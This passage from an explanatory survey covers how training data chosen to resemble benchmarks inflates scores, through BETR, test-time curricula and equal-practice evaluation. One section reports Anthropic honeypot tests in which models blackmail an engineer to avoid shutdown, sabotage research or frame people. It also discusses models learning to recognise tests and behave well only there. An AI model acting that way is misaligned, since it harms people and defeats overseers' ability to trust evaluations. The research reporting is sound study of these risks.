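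The 39 others are also a broader control than a study of one skill would need. The ten core benchmarks mostly test world knowledge, common sense and language. In the first pool, BETR aimed at the ten changed the scores on the others, compared with no selection, as follows:

| Kind of test among the 39 | No selection | BETR aimed at the ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 44.2 | 47.7 | +3.5 |
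| World knowledge | 34.7 | 35.8 | +1.1 |
| Common sense | 69.1 | 69.8 | +0.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.5 | 62.8 | +0.3 |
| Symbolic problem-solving | 22.5 | 20.8 | −1.7 |

The average stayed at 44.2 because gains on skills like those the ten benchmarks test offset a loss in symbolic problem-solving, which includes mathematics and logic. A researcher who cares about language understanding could fairly say that some of the gain transferred, but someone who reads the core average as a measure of general ability would be wrong to conclude that the model had improved overall. However, the model was behind DCLM-Baseline in all five categories.

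Leftover copies of test questions could also have affected the control scores. The researchers filtered the first pool only against test questions from the ten core benchmarks, so any model may have trained on copies of questions from the other 39. When they targeted those 39 with BETR, they used all the available questions as seeds, without separating training from test questions. The resulting model scored 46.4 on the 39 benchmarks and 65.0 on the ten core ones, so only the 65.0 is a score on held-out questions.

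### One target or many

The researchers also aimed BETR at each core benchmark separately, with a tenth of the training tokens. These are four of the ten results, with scores on the same four benchmarks. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, and TriviaQA consists of quiz questions:

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
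|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

Each benchmark's score rose by 1.9 to 25.6 points when that benchmark was the target, across all ten benchmarks. Of the 90 scores on non-target benchmarks, 50 were lower than without selection. The largest losses were in factual recall, where targeting HellaSwag cut the TriviaQA score by more than half.

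Scores on related benchmarks often rose together. Targeting ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised scores on the harder ARC-Challenge from 39.0 to 49.8 and on MMLU from 27.4 to 48.1, but lowered TriviaQA scores from 33.7 to 25.7. This improvement is broad if the skill being studied is science knowledge, but narrow if it is knowledge in general.

Part of the large gain on MMLU may come from its format. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the model has to answer with a letter. The ten models with a single target scored either below 29% or above 42%. The researchers found elsewhere that MMLU scores in this format change irregularly as models grow, while scores on a version without the letters change smoothly. Some of the selected training sets may have taught the model to answer by letter, which would let it use knowledge it already had.

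Selecting training text to resemble many benchmarks raised scores on benchmarks outside the target group more than selecting for a few did. The researchers measured the average score on ten core benchmarks while adding the 39 other benchmarks as targets, in two random orders. The average hardly changed between one and five targets, then rose as they added more. With all 39 as targets, it reached 60.9, compared with 56.0 without selection and 58.7 with the most effective single target from the core group.

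Even this broad selection lowered some scores. In the longer runs, HellaSwag fell from 60.5 with no selection to 58.3 with selection aimed at the 39, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 80.7 to 79.4. The losses were similar with the second pool. An average over many benchmarks can therefore rise while some abilities get worse.

Kim and colleagues later ran BETR with their own seven targets and again got higher scores on the targets and a lower average on the four other benchmarks. The overlap between two training sets does not reliably predict such differences. The two BETR training sets in the first pool shared 47% of their documents but produced models with different strengths. The set aimed at the 39 benchmarks shared only 32% with DCLM-Baseline, but the models trained on those two sets scored almost the same on both groups of benchmarks.

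### A safety test and training data that resembled it

The same problem arises when developers test how a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The model was tested as an AI agent in a fictional company. It had a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Such a scenario is called a *honeypot* because it tempts the model to misbehave. The researchers averaged the results of three honeypot tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

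They did not retrieve the training scenarios from a pool. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a structure similar to the tests, which gave them training data close to the test by a different route. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets:

| Training set | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
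| Test-like scenarios with better-reasoned responses | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the better-reasoned responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to think carefully about its role and to respect rules. With these instructions, the responses discussed in more detail why the unethical option was wrong. The researchers removed the instructions before training.

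The advice set looks quite different from the tests, because a user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and the model only has to give advice in a chat. Yet training on it lowered the test rate as much as training on the largest test-like set, with 1/28 of the tokens. The model trained on the advice set also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of behaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios had lowered the test rate without a corresponding improvement on broader measures like this one.

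This does not prove that low similarity made the advice set better, because Claude also rewrote each response in that set to fit the principles Anthropic has set out for Claude. The test-like sets did not get this rewriting. When the advice set was used without it, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly below the original 22%, so the quality of the responses mattered a great deal. A cleaner comparison would rewrite the responses for both kinds of scenario. The experiment does show that two models can have nearly the same score on the tests and differ in their wider behaviour.

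A low rate on the tests can hide a remaining fault because training may remove the behaviour only where the tests look for it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations of every kind, and situations like those in the tests make up 2% of the total. If training cuts the rate in those situations to 1% and changes nothing else, the overall rate becomes

$$0.02 \times 1\% + 0.98 \times 20\% \approx 19.6\%$$

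After the training, the model is almost as likely as before to misbehave outside the tests, but in 500 test scenarios the developers now see about 5 failures instead of 100. A model without the fault might also fail 5 times, so the developers can no longer use the test to distinguish the two. The tests were useful before the training because misbehaviour in them was a sign of a wider problem.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is supporting evidence at most. Kutasov and colleagues caution that even Opus 4.5's rate of 0% on the honeypot tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

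Test-like training could also teach a model to recognise tests. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, warns that training on honeypots might have this effect, though the post is mainly about training on models' written reasoning. The risk is greatest if developers generate the training scenarios and the tests by the same process. A model might then behave well only when it notices the signs of a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that such behaviour could stop test results from predicting how a model behaves in real use. It adds that a model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem if the task itself causes it and the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious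 there.

### When covering the test is the purpose

Some people would reply that if training on similar questions makes a model better at them, the training has succeeded. Developers want models to do what people ask of them, and a good benchmark includes some of those tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a general form of this objection. Developers could train models on examples of every common task instead of relying on them to handle unfamiliar ones. The practical usefulness of language models might then not depend on how well they generalise.

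The objection is right when the benchmark represents the exact task the model will do. Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer messages into twelve categories and tests it on a random sample of last month's messages. Each kind of message has the same weight in the test as in the job, so $\lambda_i = w_i$ and the gap between score and skill disappears. It is then sensible to search a pool for similar messages to train on. Kutasov and colleagues also consider it reasonable to train directly on examples of a narrow safety problem, such as one particular trick that makes a model ignore its rules. They reject this approach for the honeypot tests because they regard the failures there as signs of a much broader fault.

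When a benchmark score is used to measure a wider ability, it can mislead even if every question is relevant. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) answers a similar objection from education, that teaching to a test is harmless if the test matches the curriculum. A test can contain only relevant material and still omit most of the curriculum. If teachers move time from the omitted material to the tested material, scores rise faster than knowledge of the subject. Similarly, BETR's ten core benchmarks all test useful things, but targeting them lowered scores in symbolic problem-solving.

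Spiesberger and colleagues reply that researchers who train on tasks like those in the test should say so openly, because people usually interpret test scores on the assumption that training and test data are strictly separate. They add that a model that fills the gaps between familiar examples perfectly may still not be equivalent in practice to one that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

Wider coverage narrows the gap, as the gains from aiming at 39 benchmarks show. But a developer can tell whether the coverage is wide enough only by testing the model on tasks that were not used to choose the training data. The company that sorts customer messages also needs such a test, because when it launches a new product, customers will write about problems that were not in last month's sample. The old score will not show whether the model can sort those messages.

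## Deliberate practice on retrieved questions, and its use in comparing models

A developer who only wants a model to do well on a known list of questions can use those questions to search for similar training questions. Hübotter and colleagues turned this into a method in October 2025. They call the retrieved training set a *test-time curriculum*, because the model practises after receiving the questions it has to answer. They also trained models on random tasks from the same pool, so their results show how much of the improvement comes from the search.

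### How a test-time curriculum works

The pool holds about 265,000 tasks whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares final answers, for code it runs tests, and for general questions a small language model decides whether two answers mean the same. The method then has four steps:

1. Represent each question by the last hidden state that a language model computes for it.
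2. Use SIFT, which avoids redundant neighbours, to select 1,000 tasks for the benchmark as a whole.
3. Have the model write 16 attempts at each selected task, and check them.
4. Strengthen whatever led to the better attempts, and go through the set twice.

The search uses the test questions but not their answers. Hübotter and colleagues add a sentence to every question to specify whether a mathematics, code or general checker will mark the answer. The search also uses this sentence, which probably draws it towards tasks with the benchmark's answer format.

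The last step is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

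Difficulty therefore matters as well as similarity. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, the average size of the advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1 at 50% and 0.44 at 5%. Searching by similarity alone can fill the training set with tasks that are far too hard for the model. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Hübotter and colleagues got better mathematics results by restricting the search to tasks with an estimated success rate between 20% and 60%.

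### How much the search adds

They tested the method on seven benchmarks. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are school mathematics competitions with 30 questions each, and MATH500 is a set of 500 questions from MATH. Codeforces, CodeElo and LiveCodeBench contain programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Before training | 1,000 random tasks | 1,000 retrieved tasks | Added by retrieval |
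|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 | 9.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 3.3 |
| MATH500 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 2.6 |
| Codeforces | 20.9 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 5.5 |
| CodeElo | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 1.9 |
| Average | 31.3 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 4.4 |

The average score rose by 15.3 points, of which training on random tasks accounts for 10.9. For two other models, retrieval added 2.5 and 2.0 points on average. Retrieved tasks led to higher scores than random tasks in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. One exception was Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2025, which scored 47.5% after training on random tasks and 45.8% after training on retrieved ones.

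Single results on AIME are weak evidence, since one question is worth 3.3 points, the same amount retrieval added for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Hübotter and colleagues sampled four answers per question every ten training steps and averaged over three such measurements, for a total of twelve answers per question. With the variances in Miller's example, chance variation in the answers alone would give the difference between two models' scores a standard error of about 3 points.

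They also report the highest of these averages from the whole training run. A run of 250 steps has about eight averages that don't overlap. If the model's true accuracy stayed constant, the highest of the eight would be about 3 points too high on AIME, again using Miller's variances. The score before training isn't the highest of several, so the gains over the untrained model are somewhat inflated. The comparison between random and retrieved tasks is fairer, because both scores are the best of a run. Still, choosing the best point in training by its score on the test questions uses the test answers, which the search didn't use.

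The random tasks come from the whole pool, so a model training for a programming benchmark also practices on other subjects. For Codeforces and CodeElo, Hübotter and colleagues therefore added a baseline of random programming tasks. Training on these produced only a fraction of the improvement, which suggests that the search selected for something more specific than subject.

Some of the retrieved questions may have come from the same source as the benchmark. The pool includes the training splits of MATH and the Codeforces collection, as well as older LiveCodeBench tasks. A gain on MATH500 is therefore stronger evidence of improvement on new questions from a familiar source than of improvement in mathematics generally.

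The models also became specialised. Hübotter and colleagues scored each trained model on every benchmark. The model trained for a benchmark always did best on it, and models did much worse on benchmarks unrelated to their target. Practice for one mathematics benchmark helped on the others, and practice in code helped with mathematics more than practice in mathematics helped with code. Hübotter and colleagues scaled the scores within each benchmark, so the comparison shows which models did relatively badly but not how many points they lost.

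Specialising further sometimes helped. On AIME 2025, a separate curriculum for each of the thirty questions gave a higher score than one curriculum for the whole competition. On GPQA-Diamond, separate curricula for biology, physics and chemistry did no better than a joint one.

### Better reasoning or better formatting

A checker can mark an answer right only if it can find the answer. A model that solves a problem but does not put the result in the required box scores zero, and training can fix this without improving the model's reasoning. The training reward in this experiment included a half-point penalty for most answers that the checker could not read.

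Hübotter and colleagues derive a lower bound on the improvement that does not come from format. Call an answer *well-formed* if the program can extract it, *correct* if the reasoning behind it is right, and *accurate* if it is both. Then

$$P(\text{accurate}) = P(\text{well-formed}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{well-formed})$$

They assume that well-formed answers are at least as likely to be correct as answers in general, so $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{well-formed}) \ge P(\text{correct})$. Putting this into the first equation and dividing gives an upper limit on how often the model was right:

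$$P(\text{correct}) \le \frac{P(\text{accurate})}{P(\text{well-formed})}$$

Accuracy itself is a lower limit, since every accurate answer is correct. Taking the lower limit after training and the upper limit before it gives

$$\text{improvement} \ \ge\ P(\text{accurate after}) - \frac{P(\text{accurate before})}{P(\text{well-formed before})}$$

Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 50% after training, and 75% of the initial answers were well-formed. Formatting aside, the model was right at most 30/0.75 = 40% of the time before training, so at least 10 of the 20 points come from better reasoning, and the other 10 could come from better formatting.

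For Qwen3-8B, the bound is 15.3 of the 18.3 points gained on AIME 2025, but only 6.0 of the 15.6 gained on MATH500. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 7.5 points and the bound is −26.3. A negative bound does not mean that the reasoning got worse. The figures imply that about 61% of this model's initial answers were well-formed, so the upper limit on its initial ability is 52.5/0.61, or about 86%, which is above its final score of 60%. This upper limit is probably far too high, because answers that exceed the length limit also count as ill-formed, and a model is more likely to run out of space on hard problems.

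If the assumption fails, the bound can be too high instead. For example, a model might make 60 short, well-formed guesses and 40 long attempts that the length limit cuts off. If 12 of the guesses are correct and 20 of the long attempts contain sound reasoning, the model reasons correctly in 32% of attempts, but the formula puts the limit at 12/60 = 20%. This would overstate the improvement by up to 12 points.

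The bound also compares the trained model only with the untrained one, so it can't show how much of the 4.4 points added by retrieval comes from formatting. Random practice also teaches format, which removes much of the problem, but a random set contains fewer tasks in the benchmark's particular format.

### The checks for contamination

Hübotter and colleagues cleaned the pool by matching text. They first looked for training tasks that shared a run of 12 tokens with a test question. They removed those that also shared a run of 32 tokens or whose text was at least 75% similar, character by character. For mathematics they also required the two recorded answers to match, so a copied question could stay in the pool if its answer was written in a different form. They did not clean WebInstruct-verified, the general collection and the most likely source of practice questions for GPQA-Diamond.

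They also read some of the model's answers and found that a widely used evaluation program had been printing hidden test cases in the Codeforces and CodeElo prompts, so a strong model could handle each case separately. They removed all the examples from those prompts.

To guard against test tasks having leaked into the models' original training data, they used LiveCodeBench tasks published since February 2025. All three models improved on these tasks, by 5 to 7 points. Practicing on retrieved tasks improved scores by 1.3 and 1.0 points more than practicing on random tasks for two models, and by 0.6 points less for the third. The result supports the claim that practice helps on recent problems, but gives little support to the claim that retrieved tasks help more than random ones.

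In another check, they trained a model directly on the test questions of Codeforces and AIME 2025. It learned slightly faster than the model trained on the retrieved tasks and reached a higher score. If the retrieved set had contained a copy of every test question, the two models should have performed about equally. The gap makes that unlikely, but the set could still have contained copies of some questions. Using a judge to compare the 1,000 selected tasks with the test questions would have been a more direct check.

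### Why retrieval helped here and not in the soft contamination study

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained a model on the items closest to benchmark questions, after excluding duplicates, and found no real gain on any of three benchmarks. The two results seem to conflict, but the experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Hübotter and colleagues | Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
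| Pool | Tasks collected for practice, some from the benchmarks' own sources | Olmo 3's existing post-training data |
| Closest items | Often from similar contests or the same collection | Nothing like a MuSR mystery, and mostly easy puzzles for ZebraLogic |
| Selection | SIFT, with copies removed by matching text | Highest cosine similarity, without duplicates |
| Training | Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts | Fine-tuning on worked solutions |
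| Random baseline | Yes | No |

Some of the conflict disappears when the results are measured against the same baseline. Hübotter and colleagues' 15-point average gain is over an untrained model, and training on random tasks also produced most of that gain. Retrieval added 2 to 4 points, which is the difference that needs explaining.

The pool most likely explains the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues' pool held few useful neighbours for two of the three benchmarks, and Olmo 3 had already trained on it, so a second round may have added little. Hübotter and colleagues' pool held thousands of problems in the style of their benchmarks, but they too found signs that the pool limited the gains. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct practised on the test questions themselves, with its own most common answer to each question as the answer key, it scored 55.8% on AIME 2025, ten points more than when it practised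 on retrieved tasks.

The training method may matter too. Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to the AIME 2025 questions themselves, and its accuracy fell almost to zero and began to recover only after hundreds of steps. At first the model copied only surface features of the solutions, such as the repeated word "actually". A short round of fine-tuning on useful questions could therefore make it seem that the practice doesn't transfer. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because fine-tuning on duplicates of MuSR mysteries raised Olmo 3's score by about 20 points.

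The retrieved tasks may still have included semantic duplicates, so some of the gain from retrieval could be soft contamination. Hübotter and colleagues looked for duplicates by matching text, which misses most semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues instead used a judge to find duplicates in code.

Neither study tested these explanations. An experiment to separate them would retrieve one set from one pool, remove the duplicates with a judge, and train on the set with both methods. It would repeat this with random tasks, and then with a pool that excludes everything from the benchmark's sources.

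### Unequal practice distorts comparisons

Practice on a benchmark's kind of question also affects comparisons between models from different developers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first released in July 2024) studies this problem. It defines *training on the test task* as any use of knowledge about the test when choosing training data, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing a mixture of web text by its effect on benchmark scores. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* is an open example. The problem is that some models have had much more of this practice than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it.

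They evaluated 56 base models and fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the computation used in its pretraining, $r$ the score from guessing, and $c_e$ the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. They then gave every model the same practice and fitted the formula again. For multiple-choice tests, the practice set was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 arithmetic and algebra problems. These are the gaps in percentage points:

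| Test | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows help explain the first. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer text it gives the highest probability, without showing it lettered options. Newer and older models did about equally well in that format. The newer models pulled ahead only when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. When they removed the letters from MMLU, the newer models' lead on it almost vanished. Memorised test questions would not produce this pattern, so the newer models were probably better at answering multiple-choice questions but had little more knowledge.

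They also produced such a gap on purpose. They gave some of the older models one round of practice, which put them 8.6 points ahead of the untouched copies on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. After both groups then practiced, each gap was 0.6 points.

### Giving every model the same practice

Giving two models the same practice makes their comparison fair only if there is enough practice to make them equally familiar with the test. Suppose a score is the sum of skill and familiarity. Model A has 50 points of skill and 2 of familiarity, and model B has 45 and 12. Before practice, B wins 57 to 52. If practice brings both models to 15 points of familiarity, A wins 65 to 60, and the 5-point gap is the true difference in skill. If practice only adds 10 points to each score, B still wins 67 to 62.

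Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained every model on each benchmark's own training set, up to 50,000 examples, before scoring it. They then checked whether the benchmarks put the models in the same order, using a measure called *Kendall's tau*. It takes every pair of models and subtracts the share that two benchmarks order differently from the share that they order the same way:

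$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ranked, on average, 76% of model pairs in the same order before the practice and 88% after it. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

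Agreement alone does not prove that the new rankings are right. Heavy practice might erase real differences between models other than size, which ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and her co-authors' best evidence against this is that base models that were better at predicting ordinary recent text before any practice also tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterward, with an average tau of 0.78, so practice alone did not create the order. However, they left out six benchmarks where training behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and equal practice might work less well on such tests.

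The rankings show which model is the best starting point for further training. For someone who wants to use a model as it is, its ordinary score is the relevant measure.

### When there is no suitable training set

Giving models equal practice requires choosing practice material, and that choice can change the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that one small mathematics model's score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four collections its 1,000 worked training solutions came from. Many benchmarks, including AIME, have no official training set.

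The same work, published in March 2026, describes a version that needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question first teaches the model the format. The model then trains on the test questions without being given the correct answers. It generates 32 answers to each question, and training rewards those that match the most common one.

The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Changing the single labelled question moved the MATH500 score by less than a point. In another test, models practised on half of MATH500 and scored almost the same on both halves, so they had not just settled on answers to particular questions. They may still have learned the benchmark's style, which is intended here as long as every model learns it equally.

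Some published gains also shrink under this method. On mathematics benchmarks, models fine-tuned for reasoning led their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by an average of 27 points. After every model received the same practice, the lead nearly disappeared. Models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

Majority voting fails when a model starts out too weak. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a model that skipped the first step learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. The method is also unsuitable for writing code, because two correct programs may have little text in common. However, it takes less time than practice with a large training set. In a test on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as ordinary scoring, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

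Retrieval could supply the practice material instead. Hübotter and colleagues suggest using test-time curricula to prepare all models for a benchmark in a standard way. Every model should then receive the same retrieved set, which requires using the same embedding model for all of them. They did this by using Qwen3-8B's hidden states throughout. Difficulty would still be a problem, because a weak model learns nothing from tasks it never solves, while a stronger one learns a lot from them.

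Giving models equal practice could also help researchers study transfer. Suppose a model trained on retrieved questions leads the random baseline by 8 points. The researcher gives both models the same further practice on the benchmark's kind of question and scores them again. If the lead shrinks to 1 point, most of it probably came from familiarity that the baseline could quickly gain. If it stays near 8, the retrieved questions taught the model something that this practice does not. The practice questions need the same search for duplicates as the original training set, because a leaked test question would raise both scores and could hide a real difference.
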